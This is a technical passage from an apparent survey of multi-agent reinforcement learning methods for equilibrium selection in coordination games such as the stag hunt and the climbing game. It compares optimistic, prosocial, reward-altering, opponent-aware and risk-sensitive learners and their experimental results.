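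The three-agent climbing game has such payoffs. The agents receive 11 if all three play A and 7 if all three play B, but −30 in four of the six cases where exactly two play A. Any sum of individual and pairwise terms, evaluated on the eight joint actions made up of A and B, has the same total over those with an odd number of As as over those with an even number. In this game, the totals are 11 and −83, so no choice of pairwise terms can fit the table.

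### How Pareto-AC compared with other methods

Christianos and colleagues ran nine methods with five random seeds each: Pareto-AC, PACDCG, MAA2C, MAPPO, VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, QPLEX and Friend Q-learning. Michael Littman introduced Friend Q-learning in 2001. Each agent learns joint-action values with the target

r + γ · max over a₁′, a₂′ of Q(s′, a₁′, a₂′)

and then plays its part of the joint action with the highest value. It makes the same assumption about partners as Pareto-AC but has no separate policy network.

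The following methods reached a best equilibrium in at least one of the three matrix games:

| Method | Climbing, two agents | Climbing, three agents | Penalty game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-AC | yes | yes | yes |
| PACDCG | yes | no | yes |
| QPLEX | yes | no | yes |
| Friend Q-learning | yes | yes | no |
| MAPPO | no | no | yes |
| MAA2C | no | no | yes |

VDN, QMIX and QTRAN each missed the best equilibrium in at least one game too.

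The larger tasks also penalise failed attempts to cooperate. In Boulder Push, two agents on an 8 × 8 grid must push a boulder to the edge. They earn 0.1 for each joint push and lose 0.1 when one pushes alone, and the best joint policy has an expected return of 1.35 per agent. Pareto-AC had the highest returns, although its returns were negative during the first half of training because the agents kept trying penalised pushes. VDN and QMIX learned to finish the task but still miscoordinated at times. PACDCG's final return was slightly above zero.

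In the foraging tasks, agents earn 1 for collecting a food item together and lose 0.6 for a failed attempt. When there were two agents and both were needed, only Pareto-AC and PACDCG earned clearly more than zero. This is hard for averaging learners because, if both agents are next to the food and only the next step counts, trying to collect it is worthwhile only when the partner also tries more than 27% of the time. A partner choosing at random among four moves and a collection attempt tries 20% of the time.

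In the three-agent version, some food items need only part of the team. Pareto-AC earned close to the maximum of 1, while PACDCG and MAPPO earned about 0.6 because they failed on items that needed all three agents. Friend Q-learning also earned more than zero. PACDCG learned two StarCraft tasks with seven and nine agents, too many for Pareto-AC. These tasks do not punish failed cooperation, and other methods also solved them, so they show only that the approximation is practical.

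#### Twenty-one small games

Christianos and colleagues also tested Pareto-AC, Friend Q-learning, MAA2C and independent Q-learning on no-conflict games with two agents and two actions. They used all 21 structurally distinct games in which neither agent is indifferent between any two outcomes. Pareto-AC and Friend Q-learning found the best equilibrium in every game with every seed, while MAA2C and independent Q-learning did not consistently find it in three games. Only six of the 21 games have more than one equilibrium, so only those six test whether an algorithm chooses the best one.

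The payoffs make these games an easy test for averaging learners. Each agent ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4, so the action that can bring 4 averages at least (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 against a random partner, and the other action averages at most (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. Random play therefore never favours the worse equilibrium. At most, it leaves the two actions tied, which happens in exactly the three games that caused trouble. Chance then decides which way the feedback loop goes, which fits the inconsistent results. The original stag hunt is a harder test because random play favours the hare.

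### Why MAPPO and MAA2C solved the penalty game

The usual explanation does not easily account for the success of MAPPO and MAA2C in the penalty game. Both methods average over their partners' actions, and random play favours the safe action much more strongly in this game than in the climbing game, where both failed.

Other experiments gave the opposite result. With the same penalty, Zhao and colleagues' MAPPO agents settled on (B, B), as did independent Q-learning, independent PPO and three other algorithms in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), by Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues. Those five algorithms earned about 2 per round with penalties of 25 or more.

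The entropy bonus is a likely reason for the difference. Christianos and colleagues found that their actor-critic methods did better when the bonus's weight (the entropy coefficient, called temperature here) started large and fell during training. For Pareto-AC, it started at 20 in the two-agent climbing game and at 4 in the other two matrix games, and fell to 0.1 over the first 80% of training. They list exact values only for Pareto-AC and PACDCG. If MAPPO and MAA2C also started near 4, the equilibrium near (B, B) in the penalty game was unstable, as calculated earlier, and small differences between the agents could move them to (A, C) or (C, A).

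The same temperature, T = 4, does not help averaging learners in the climbing game. Agents that start from random play settle where both choose A less than 1% of the time. The row agent mixes B and C, and the column agent mostly plays B. As the temperature falls, they move to (B, B). The idealised model of entropy bonuses predicts both results. Confirming this explanation would require running MAPPO on the penalty game with several starting temperatures.

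The large coefficients also affect how to interpret Pareto-AC's success. If its actor maximised the exact best-case scores in the climbing game with a temperature of 20, the row agent would choose A, B and C about 39%, 32% and 30% of the time. This near-random play gives the critic many samples of (A, A). Pareto-AC's results therefore reflect both best-case scoring and heavy early exploration, while OptiMAPPO's results show what happens when the other settings stay the same.

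### Degrees of optimism

Hysteretic and lenient rules lie between the average and the best case, but their designers chose them by intuition. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive an intermediate score from the theory of risk. In a single-step game, it is equivalent to giving action a the value

(1/β) ln E[e^(βr)],

where the expectation is over the partners' current behaviour and β sets the degree of optimism. As β approaches zero, the score approaches the average, and as β grows, it approaches the best case.

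Applied to a joint policy, the formula also equals the maximum, over alternative joint policies, of expected return minus a penalty for departing from the current policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence divided by β. A small β limits the alternative to slight improvements on the current policy, and increasing β weakens the penalty until almost any alternative is possible.

Zhang, Li and colleagues assume a common reward, but the formula also works with each agent's own payoffs in the stag hunt. Against a random partner, the stag scores higher when

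e^(4β) + 1 > e^(3β) + e^(2β),

which holds for any β above 0.28. The next table compares the scoring rules.

| Scoring rule | Stag, random partner | Hare, random partner | Partner's probability of stag above which stag scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.67 |
| Hysteretic, h = 0.1 | 3.64 | 2.91 | 0.17 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 3.33 | 2.62 | 0.16 |
| Best case | 4.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

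Zhang and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy is a stationary point of their objective exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. This kind of optimism therefore shrinks the worse equilibrium's basin of attraction but doesn't remove the equilibrium, so agents that have already settled on hunting hare have no incentive to switch.

The experiments include a small grid where two agents do best by meeting at one cell but lose 10 if one of them strays from it. With exact calculations, the ordinary method concentrated on a safer cell, while the optimistic method concentrated on the best cell. This is the same pattern as in the stag hunt, but in a game with several states.

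A second experiment, in which two agents keep a ball balanced on a table, gives weaker evidence. Over ten seeds, the most optimistic setting averaged 169.2, hysteretic Q-learning 167.9 and ordinary Q-learning 167.1. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Optimism without seeing the partners' actions

Pareto-AC needs to know the partners' actions during training. MaxMax Q-Learning, or MMQ, which Zhu and colleagues developed, does without them by using the next state as a clue. If the agent's own action can lead to several next states in a deterministic environment, the differences must come from its partners. The agent learns to predict a range for the next state, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of each coordinate. It draws samples from this range, adds the state that actually occurred, and trains towards

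max over s′ of [R(s, s′) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where R is a learned estimate of the reward. The outer maximum selects the best outcome that the partners might bring about, and the inner one selects the agent's own best next action.

In navigation tasks, two agents must enter a target zone together and receive a penalty if only one is inside. Zhu and colleagues ran each method with eight seeds. The comparison methods were independent learners based on DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, and a hysteretic version of the same learners. These are the mean returns, where higher is better:

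| Task | MMQ | Hysteretic | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, penalty 0.2 | −15.7 | −19.1 | −30.9 |
| Navigation, penalty 0.5 | −18.0 | −50.1 | −60.3 |
| Chasing a moving prey, penalty 0.5 | −35.3 | −49.4 | −56.6 |

The larger penalty barely affects MMQ but ruins the performance of the other two, much as a large penalty does for averaging learners in the matrix games. Hysteretic learners still give some weight to bad outcomes, so a heavy enough penalty can make them avoid the target too.

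MMQ differs from its competitors in its scoring and also in subtracting a constant from every reward, which makes rarely visited states look better at first and encourages the agents to explore them. Zhu and colleagues found that this subtraction improved performance significantly in a simpler movement game. In that game and a robot-running task, MMQ beat the other methods even with a single sampled state, when it takes the maximum over only two possibilities. Part of its advantage may therefore come from exploration or from the learned models.

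### When the best case misleads

#### Values that are too high

Taking the maximum over uncertain estimates tends to select ones that are too high. When those estimates serve as training targets, the errors can build up from step to step. In the two-agent foraging task, Christianos and colleagues varied N, the number of actual rewards that the critic's target includes before it relies on an estimated maximum. With N = 2, 5 or 10, the estimates stayed close to the actual returns, and the agents earned nearly 1. With N = 1, the critic overestimated returns and the agents did much worse.

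The remedy is somewhat less optimistic because the actual rewards include the effects of the partners' mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem in deep hysteretic Q-learning on cooking tasks, where the most optimistic setting had the highest value estimates and the worst performance. OptiMAPPO avoids this problem by estimating advantages under the agents' current policies. However, it learned more slowly at first on the robot-control tasks because it discards data with negative advantages.

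#### Lucky rewards

Random rewards can mislead an optimistic independent learner, as in a version of the climbing game that Matignon and colleagues describe. In this version, (B, B) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of always giving 7. Under distributed Q-learning, each agent's estimated value eventually reaches 14 for B and only 11 for A, so both agents choose B, although (B, B) gives an average reward of 7.

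A hysteretic learner can avoid this only if h falls within a narrow range. Against a random partner, h must be below about 0.14 for both agents to prefer A to the safe action C, and above about 0.07 for both to prefer A to the gamble on B. Lenient learners return to averaging later in training, which should correct the score of an action that was only lucky. Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues extended leniency to deep Q-learning in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). On object-carrying tasks, some with random rewards, their lenient agents were more likely than hysteretic ones to learn the optimal policy.

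Pareto-AC is less prone to this mistake because its critic sees partners' actions during training and can store an average reward for each joint action. (B, B) would still have a value of about 7, and Pareto-AC would take the maximum only over the partner's choice. MMQ's learned reward model can also smooth out random rewards, and MMQ kept its lead when Zhu and colleagues added moderate noise to the rewards or movements. But if the environment produces a good next state by chance, MMQ can wrongly attribute it to the partners.

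#### Equally good equilibria

In the penalty game, Friend Q-learners had the same difficulty as Claus and Boutilier's agents that explored by best possible value, because actions A and C both had a best-case value of 10. At some evaluations the learners chose the same action, and at others they chose actions from different equilibria and received −100.

Christianos and colleagues attribute Pareto-AC's success in this game to its policy network, which settles on one equilibrium. This explanation is incomplete because, with exact scores, A and C are both worth 10 whatever the partner does, so the update doesn't reward an agent for matching its partner. If each agent broke the tie at random, the chance of all five runs succeeding would be 1 in 32. Errors in the critic's estimates, which change as the agents concentrate on particular joint actions, may have helped them coordinate.

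#### Partners that do not cooperate

The assumption that partners will do what is best for the agent is justified only in no-conflict games. In the game of chicken, best-case scoring favours going straight, on the assumption that the other agent will give way, so both go straight and crash. Even in a no-conflict game, the partner has to be able and willing to learn. If a partner always hunts hares, an independent learner soon hunts them too and earns 2 per round. A Pareto-AC agent with accurate values still scores the stag at 4 and the hare at 3, so it keeps hunting the stag and earns nothing.

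## Changing the rewards or anticipating the partners' learning

If agents reinforce each other's choices until they settle on whichever equilibrium their starting policies favour, moving the boundary between the basins of attraction should change how often they reach the better equilibrium. Optimistic scoring moves this boundary by changing how an agent values its own actions. Designers can also move it by changing the rewards or by making each agent's update account for how its partner will learn.

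In the stag hunt, both approaches account for effects that the ordinary gradient leaves out. If p is agent 1's probability of hunting the stag and q is agent 2's, agent 1's gradient is 3q − 2. Raising p also always increases agent 2's return, at the rate 1 + 3q, but agent 1's gradient does not include this benefit.

### Giving an agent a stake in its partner's reward

The direct remedy is to pay the agent for the benefit. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give agent i the reward

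(1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ,

where Rⱼ is its partner's reward and α is its level of prosociality. A selfish agent has α = 0, and an agent with α = 0.5 weighs both rewards equally, which amounts to maximising their sum. Agent 1's gradient becomes

(1 − α)(3q − 2) + α(1 + 3q) = 3q − 2 + 3α,

so it moves toward the stag when q exceeds 2/3 − α. If both agents maximise the sum, the tipping point falls from 2/3 to 1/6. For agents that adjust their probabilities directly, the better equilibrium's basin grows from 22% of the square to 94%, and two agents that start at one half now end up hunting the stag.

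Peysakhovich and Lerer prove the general result for what they call generalised stag hunts. Two stag hunters earn h each, a lone hare hunter c, two hare hunters m each and a lone stag hunter g, with h > c ≥ m > g. The tipping point is

[(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − c − g).

It falls as α rises, so the better equilibrium's basin grows as either agent becomes more prosocial. At α = (m − g)/(c − g), which is 2/3 in the stag hunt used here, hunting the stag is at least as good as hunting the hare whatever the partner does. If at least one agent is at or above that level, learning reaches the better equilibrium from any starting point inside the square.

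Changing only one agent is the more informative test, because the other keeps its original rewards, learning rule and starting policy. Suppose agent 1 has α = 0.5, agent 2 is selfish, and both start with a one-half probability of choosing the stag. Agent 2 first moves toward the hare, as it would with any partner at one half. Agent 1 moves toward the stag, and its probability passes 2/3 by the time agent 2's has dropped to about 0.46. Agent 2 then moves back toward the stag, and both settle there. The dividing line is now p + q = 5/6, and the better equilibrium's basin covers 65% of the square.

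Peysakhovich and Lerer's policy-gradient experiments are consistent with this. In a two-agent stag hunt, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, although neither change guaranteed success. Making agent 1 prosocial can affect agent 2 only through agent 1's behaviour, the channel that the feedback premise describes.

One prosocial agent is not enough to reach the stag from a random start when the risk is extreme. If a lone stag hunter gets −100, the tipping point is 0.990 for a selfish agent and 0.485 for an agent with α = 0.5. With one agent of each kind, the agents reach the stag only if their probabilities of hunting it add up to more than about 1.48, so a random start still leads to the hare. If both agents share rewards, a random start leads to the stag in every symmetric stag hunt. Both agents then get the same reward from a mismatch, whoever caused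 it, so the best response to a partner that picks either action with equal probability depends only on h and m, and h is larger.

#### Larger groups

With five agents, the effect of making one agent prosocial depended on who interacted with whom. In a star network, where four outer agents each play only with a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group hunted the stag. In a fully connected network, a single prosocial agent had little influence. The stag hunt's payoffs suggest why. If the central agent always hunts the stag, each outer agent can rely on its only partner. In the fully connected network, a selfish agent has one such partner and three that still act at random, so its partners hunt the stag 62.5% of the time on average, just short of the 67% needed to make hunting the stag its better choice.

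Sharing rewards also failed in the weak-link game, in which five agents each choose an effort eᵢ from 0 to 5 and receive A · min(e) − eᵢ. Everyone does best if all choose 5. Peysakhovich and Lerer found poor coordination even when every agent was prosocial and A was high. Raising effort from 4 to 5 helps only if all four partners choose 5, which happens once in 1,296 rounds on average if they choose at random. A selfish agent therefore prefers 5 to 4 only if A is above 1,296. If the agent gives half its weight to its own reward and half to the group's average, each unit of effort subtracts 0.6 from its weighted reward instead of 1, but A must still be above about 780. Sharing rewards does little about the main obstacle, which is that the partners are unreliable.

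For the same reason, reward sharing can't help in the climbing game or the penalty game. Their agents already receive a common reward.

#### Grid games

The grid games provide a test that keeps the equilibrium payoffs fixed. In Harvest, an agent gets 1 point for picking a young plant, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that changing how long plants stay young affects what random policies earn but not the payoffs of either equilibrium. One prosocial agent helped in Harvest, because randomly moving agents often come across mature plants and a partner easily learns to wait.

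Making one agent prosocial helped little in the Markov Stag Hunt, where a stag chases the nearest agent and injures it unless both agents step on the stag together. Early in training, the chased agent usually meets the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to stay away. In a version where the stag runs away, the agents never learned to hunt it because random movement rarely brought both onto the stag at once.

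#### Gifts

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, leave the agents selfish but let each one give its partner a fixed amount of reward along with its action. Giving always costs the giver, so it never happens in a pure equilibrium of the single-step game, and the original equilibria remain. They trained deep Q-learners 1,024 times per game, with gifts of 10, in stag hunts that pay 2 for a joint hunt and 1 for foraging:

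| Payoff for hunting alone | Success without gifts | Success with gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to gifts that reduce the recipient's risk. However, the recipient keeps the gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift does not change the difference in reward between the two actions. In their model of softmax learners with exact gradients, gifts can help in another way. Because giving loses so much reward, agents quickly learn to prefer the two actions without a gift, and the one they already play more often is strengthened more. This favours the action an agent initially prefers, regardless of risk, and so moves the boundary closer to one half (from 7/8 in the middle row, for example). The experiment shows that the extra actions changed the outcome, but not that they did so by making hunting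 safer.

### Training on altered rewards

Tang and colleagues use reward randomisation, which changes the game's rewards for part of the training. The method samples several reward functions at random, trains a separate pair of agents on each with policy gradient, and evaluates every pair on the original game. It keeps the best pair and, if necessary, trains it further on the original rewards.

The theorem for the stag hunt assumes that all four payoffs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and that learning starts from random policies. It states that N such rounds all fail to find the better equilibrium with probability at most 0.6ᴺ, but the exact constant is 0.625. A random payoff table is equally likely to make the stag always better, the hare always better, matching the partner better, or mismatching better. Learning ends with both agents hunting the stag in every game of the first kind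 and, by symmetry, in half of the matching games, which together make up 3/8 of all games. It never does so in the other two kinds. The proof omits the case in which both agents in a mismatching game start out moving toward the stag but end up choosing different actions. The chance that all N rounds fail is therefore 0.625ᴺ, or 0.9% after ten rounds instead of 0.6%.

The correction does not change the main conclusion that the failure rate no longer depends on how risky the original game is. A success takes 2.7 rounds on average, compared with about 5,200 random restarts in the game with a payoff of −100.

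In the ten-round stag hunt with a payoff of −50, agents trained with a reward only for joint stag hunts earned a total of 74.8 on the original rewards, out of a maximum of 80. Agents given ordinary training earned 20. Agents trained with rewards only for mismatching earned −470, the total for a mismatch in every round.

#### Grid worlds and Agar.io

In Monster-Hunt, two agents on a 5 × 5 grid earn 5 each for catching a monster together, lose 2 for meeting it alone and earn 2 for an apple. Reward randomisation found a better strategy than six alternatives, including shared rewards, extra exploration and a baseline that kept the best of the same number of pairs trained on the original rewards. The gain over that baseline did not come just from making more attempts. Some of the altered rewards removed the penalty for meeting the monster alone, and agents trained on them learned to wait for it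 together in a corner. With further training on the original rewards, agents learned to meet first and then go after the monster together.

That last stage also bears on the feedback premise, because the agents kept cooperating after they returned to ordinary learning on the ordinary rewards. Policy gradient could therefore maintain and even improve the cooperative outcome, and it had failed earlier because of its starting policies.

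Tang and colleagues also used Agar.io, an online game in which players steer cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents can surround prey together, but the larger can then eat the smaller. These are the average rewards over three seeds:

| Training method | Penalty for losing mass | No penalty for losing mass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Best of several ordinary runs | 3.8 | 3.3 |
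| Fully shared reward | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Reward randomisation with further training | 4.3 | 8.9 |

With a penalty for losing mass, choosing the best of several ordinary runs recovers most of the gain. Without the penalty, agents with fully shared rewards almost never hunted together, because one agent could increase their total reward by letting itself be eaten by the other. Similar behavior explains part of the 8.9 score. The best agents hunted together but also took turns feeding parts of themselves to each other, which carries no penalty under these rules. The score therefore overstates how much they gained by overcoming the risk of cooperation.

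#### Removing the penalty first

Shi and colleagues change only one part of the reward. Their curriculum method, CURO, first trains agents with a reduced penalty for failed coordination and then moves them to the original task. If this is not enough, it tries an intermediate stage with a somewhat larger penalty. In their predator-prey task, with the original penalty of 2, attempting a catch is worthwhile only if agents make attempts more than one time in seven. Agents that have learned to catch prey without the penalty should already attempt catches more often than that when the penalty returns.

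A good starting policy can still deteriorate. Agents trained without a penalty had no reason to avoid lone attempts, so they probably make many of them when the penalty returns, and these bad experiences soon fill the memory they learn from. Shi and colleagues therefore carry over the agents' past experience as well as their learned values, which worked better than carrying over the values alone.

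CURO and the weighted method WQMIX both solved a task with eight predators and eight prey, where QMIX and QPLEX failed. When the task grew to 16 predators and each catch required three, only CURO succeeded. It also won nearly all battles on four StarCraft maps with an added penalty for losing allied units. CURO (2022) depends on an explicit penalty term that a designer can reduce. The multi-round method of Tao and colleagues (2026) also changes payoffs between rounds of training, but it calculates the changes from what the agents have already achieved, so nobody has to identify the penalty.

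### Anticipating the partner's next update

An agent can also remain selfish, keep the original rewards and take into account that its behaviour affects what its partner learns. If agent 1 hunts the stag more often, agent 2's gradient, 3p − 2, rises by three times as much, and agent 2 moves further toward the stag. That benefits agent 1, whose return rises with q at the rate 1 + 3p. Adding this indirect effect to the ordinary gradient gives

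(3q − 2) + 3λ(1 + 3p),

where λ combines the size of the partner's expected step with the weight on the correction. Shared rewards credit an agent with what its stag hunting does for its partner. This term credits it with what its partner's later stag hunting will do for the agent itself.

If both agents use the correction, the tipping point is (2 − 3λ)/(3 + 9λ). At λ = 0.05, the tipping point is 0.54 and the better equilibrium has a basin of 43%. At λ = 0.1, the tipping point falls to 0.44 and the basin grows to 62%. Agents that start at one half therefore converge to hare at λ = 0.05 and to stag at λ = 0.1.

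Shcherbinin and colleagues study a more general version called Meta-MAPG, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2021 to help agents adapt quickly. An agent looks several updates ahead and differentiates its eventual return with respect to its present policy. The resulting gradient has three terms: the ordinary policy gradient, an own-learning term for how the present policy affects the agent's later updates, and a peer-learning term for how it affects the partners' updates.

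The correction provably enlarges the region of guaranteed convergence around a desired equilibrium if it points toward that equilibrium from nearby. In a stag hunt, it raised the share of starting points on a 21 × 21 grid that led to cooperation from 27.0% to 42.6%. The added starting points lay along the old boundary, and every point that had led to cooperation without the correction still did.

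To find out which term was responsible, they ran each separately over 100 seeds:

| Update | Stag hunt | Iterated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term | 42% | 32% |
| With both terms | 42% | 37% |

The stag hunt explains why the own-learning term has no effect. For small steps, the term changes how fast an agent's strategy changes, but whether hunting the stag is better depends only on the partner, so the tipping point stays the same. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where agents can respond to earlier moves, peer-learning agents cooperated four times as often as the others.

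When Shcherbinin and colleagues scaled up ordinary gradients to match the size of Meta-MAPG's early updates, success stayed at 27.2%, compared with 43.3% for Meta-MAPG, so larger steps did not explain Meta-MAPG's advantage. Strengthening the correction raised success steadily, from 29.8% with no correction to 62.8% at the highest setting.

However, the headline figure averages over starting points across the whole square, and training usually begins near the middle. In the simple model above, if the basin covers less than half the square, the tipping point is above one half. The correction that reached 42.6% would therefore probably not lead agents that start out acting randomly to the better equilibrium.

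#### Why the correction is temporary

At an equilibrium, the ordinary gradient doesn't push any agent away, but the peer-learning term is generally not zero. If that term stays on, agents can settle slightly away from the equilibrium, at a distance roughly proportional to the term's strength. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore fade it out once the agents should be in the right basin of attraction, after which the usual local convergence theorem applies.

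In the stag hunt, it made no measurable difference whether the correction was permanent or temporary. Over 80 seeds, agents cooperated in 41.25% of runs with a permanent correction and 42.5% with a temporary one. At the stag equilibrium, the gradient and the correction both push toward more stag hunting, which is already at its maximum, so the agents' policies don't drift away.

#### Neural networks

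The method has not yet worked reliably with neural-network policies. Shcherbinin and colleagues tested an approximate version with 25 seeds per task. In a cooking task where neither agent can make soup alone, agents with the peer-learning term had an average return of 4.8, against 3.1 for independent PPO. But without one run that returned 117, their average would be about 0.1. Four of the 25 independent PPO runs learned the task to some degree. Every method had a median return of zero. Agents that switched the correction off at a fixed time never learned the task, perhaps because they had not reached the right basin by then. The other four tasks showed no clear difference between methods.

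### Making the worse equilibrium unstable

Changing the rewards or anticipating a partner's learning usually leaves the worse equilibrium with a basin of attraction. In *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (October 2026), Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues try to eliminate that basin. They stack all the agents' gradients into one vector and multiply it by a matrix before each update. The matrix varies with the joint policy so that learning is stable near the desired equilibrium, while small deviations grow near the other. Neither equilibrium moves, because a gradient of zero remains zero after multiplication.

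In their stag hunt, each agent chooses a degree of commitment to the stag, and both equilibria lie inside the range of possible commitments. Ordinary gradient play reached the stag equilibrium from 36 of 81 starting points, and the new method reached it from all 81.

This success depends on the two hunters' payoffs having unusually different weights, 1 and 0.015. Mahesh and colleagues prove that no such matrix can destabilise an equilibrium at which the agents affect each other's gradients equally. Agents always do so in common-reward games and in games with an ordinary potential function, and they would in this stag hunt if both hunters had the same weight. A matrix could still change the size of the basins in those games, much as the choice between adjusting probabilities and adjusting softmax scores does.

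The agents also can't run the method independently. In this two-agent game, no matrix that rescales each agent's gradient separately can destabilise the hare equilibrium, so each update must include the partner's gradient. The designer must also know where both equilibria are. Someone who knows the better equilibrium could start the agents near it, and ordinary gradient play would keep them there, so the method would be most useful when the designer cannot choose the starting point.

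### What a designer must know in advance

| Method | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Shared rewards | The partners' rewards, and that sharing them does not invite exploitation |
| Gifts | How large a gift has to be for the risk in the game |
| Reward randomisation | Which events the reward depends on, and how to rank the outcomes |
| CURO | Which part of the reward penalises failed coordination |
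| Meta-MAPG | How the partners learn, and when to switch off the correction |
| Metric-based selection | Both equilibria, and how the agents' gradients change near them |

In the stag hunt, sharing rewards and anticipating the partner change the direction in which the feedback between agents first pushes them, but leave the feedback itself intact. None of these methods succeeds solely because it weakens that feedback. Their success therefore supports the combination of the first and fourth premises, in which average payoffs set the initial direction and mutual adjustment carries the agents the rest of the way to an equilibrium. Success in a large task such as Agar.io is weaker support, because a method can raise rewards there for reasons unrelated to a basin boundary.

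A more demanding test would vary the strength of an intervention and check where the outcome changes. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared only α = 0 and α = 0.5. For two agents in the stag hunt, the feedback account predicts a switch from hare to stag at α = 1/6 if both are prosocial and at α = 1/3 if only one is. This assumes that each agent starts with a one-half probability of choosing stag and that both adjust their probabilities directly at equal rates.

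## Risk-neutral learners, risk-averse learners and the value of the safer equilibrium

Most of the learners described so far are risk-neutral, although people often call the hare equilibrium the risk-averse outcome. They maximise expected return, which ignores how widely an action's rewards vary. Against a partner who chooses by tossing a coin, a risk-neutral agent picks the hare only because it averages 2.5 and the stag 2. If a joint stag hunt gave each hunter a reward of 5.2, the stag would average 2.6 and the same agent would pick it, even though a lone stag hunter would still get nothing.

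Risk dominance is a property of a game's payoffs, while risk aversion is a property of an agent's preferences.

### Scoring actions by their risk

The score that Zhang, Li and colleagues used for optimistic agents, (1/β) ln E[e^(βr)], is called the entropic risk measure. They used only positive β, but the measure also works with negative β. For β near zero, it is close to the average reward plus β/2 times the variance. A positive β therefore makes an agent risk-seeking, meaning that it favors variable rewards, while a negative β makes it risk-averse.

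Take β = 0.5 and a partner that hunts the stag half the time. The scores are

stag: 2 ln[(e² + 1)/2] = 2.87

hare: 2 ln[(e^1.5 + e)/2] = 2.56,

so this agent prefers the stag, against the same partner that leads a risk-neutral agent to the hare. More generally, the stag scores higher when the partner hunts it with a probability above

(e^(2β) − 1)/(e^(4β) − e^(3β) + e^(2β) − 1).

| β | Stag, random partner | Hare, random partner | Tipping point |
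|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.67 | 2.38 | 0.96 |
| −0.5 | 1.13 | 2.44 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.87 | 2.56 | 0.37 |

Truly risk-averse agents need a far more reliable partner than the usual learners do, and they can even reject a risk-dominant equilibrium. For example, if a lone stag hunter earns 1.5 instead of 0, the stag equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. But hunting hare still guarantees 2, so an agent with β below about −0.40 prefers hare when its partner acts randomly.

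In Liu and Fang's approach, agents learn the whole distribution of returns and give extra weight to its upper tail, which makes them more tolerant of failed stag hunts. A simpler approach subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average return, but this also penalises unexpectedly high returns. If the multiple is above 0.2, an agent prefers a certain reward of 1 to an equal chance of 1 or 11, even though the gamble never gives less than 1. An agent using the entropic measure always prefers the gamble.

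### Risk attitudes in large populations

*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* proves how these attitudes affect which equilibrium is stochastically stable. In the basic model, agents from one population meet at random to play a symmetric two-action game. They revise their actions one at a time, usually choosing the action with the higher entropic score but occasionally making a mistake.

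When the payoff-dominant equilibrium differs from the maximin equilibrium (the one whose action has the best worst-case payoff), there is a single cutoff for β. A large population with rare mistakes spends nearly all its time at the payoff-dominant equilibrium if β is above the cutoff, and at the maximin equilibrium if β is below it. In the stag hunt, hunting stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium and hunting hare is the maximin equilibrium.

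If all mistakes are equally likely, the cutoff is the β at which the tipping point equals one half, or about 0.28 for the stag hunt. In a population of 100 risk-neutral agents, it takes 67 mistakes to leave the hare equilibrium and 34 to leave the stag equilibrium. At β = 0.5, it takes 38 mistakes to leave hare and 63 to leave stag. If mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, as in log-linear learning, the cutoff rises to about 0.42. Between 0.28 and 0.42, moving from hare to stag takes fewer mistakes than moving back, but those mistakes lose more payoff. Stag is therefore selected if all mistakes are equally likely, and hare is selected under log-linear learning.

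Risk attitude doesn't affect which equilibrium is selected when one equilibrium has both the higher payoff and the better worst case. For example, suppose two stag hunters earn 4 each, a lone stag hunter 1, a lone hare hunter 0 and two hare hunters 2 each. A large population then selects the stag at every β, and so do two separate populations, even if their attitudes differ. When no equilibrium has both advantages, the two-population case is still unsolved for the rule that makes mistakes rarer when they lose more payoff.

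One result applies to symmetric games with any number of actions, if all mistakes are equally likely. If the payoff for coordinating on one action exceeds the highest possible payoff from any other action by d, a large enough population selects that action whenever β is above (ln 2)/d. In Wei and Luke's three-action game, the best outcome has a payoff of 10 and the other actions yield at most 7, so any β above 0.23 is enough. The result does not cover the climbing game, which is not symmetric, or the penalty game, whose best equilibria require the two agents to choose different actions.

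All of this concerns agents that know the payoffs and respond to the current mix of actions in the population. Learners that estimate payoffs from samples may behave differently.

### A stag hunt on a grid

In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) trained agents with adjustable risk aversion in a stag hunt with many states. Two agents move around a 9 × 9 grid for 75 steps, pick up a stag or a hare, and meet to collect their payoffs. Hares lie near the starting points and stags in the corners. Each agent receives 4 if both bring stags and 2 if both bring hares. If only one brings a stag, that agent receives 0 and the other receives 2.

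The algorithm estimates the value of every joint action and computes a quantal response equilibrium for risk-averse agents at each step. With the risk parameter τ at 0.5 or more, agents learned to exchange stags and earned a team return near 60. With τ at 0.05 or less, they settled on hares and earned about 20. Two comparison methods without risk aversion also settled on stags.

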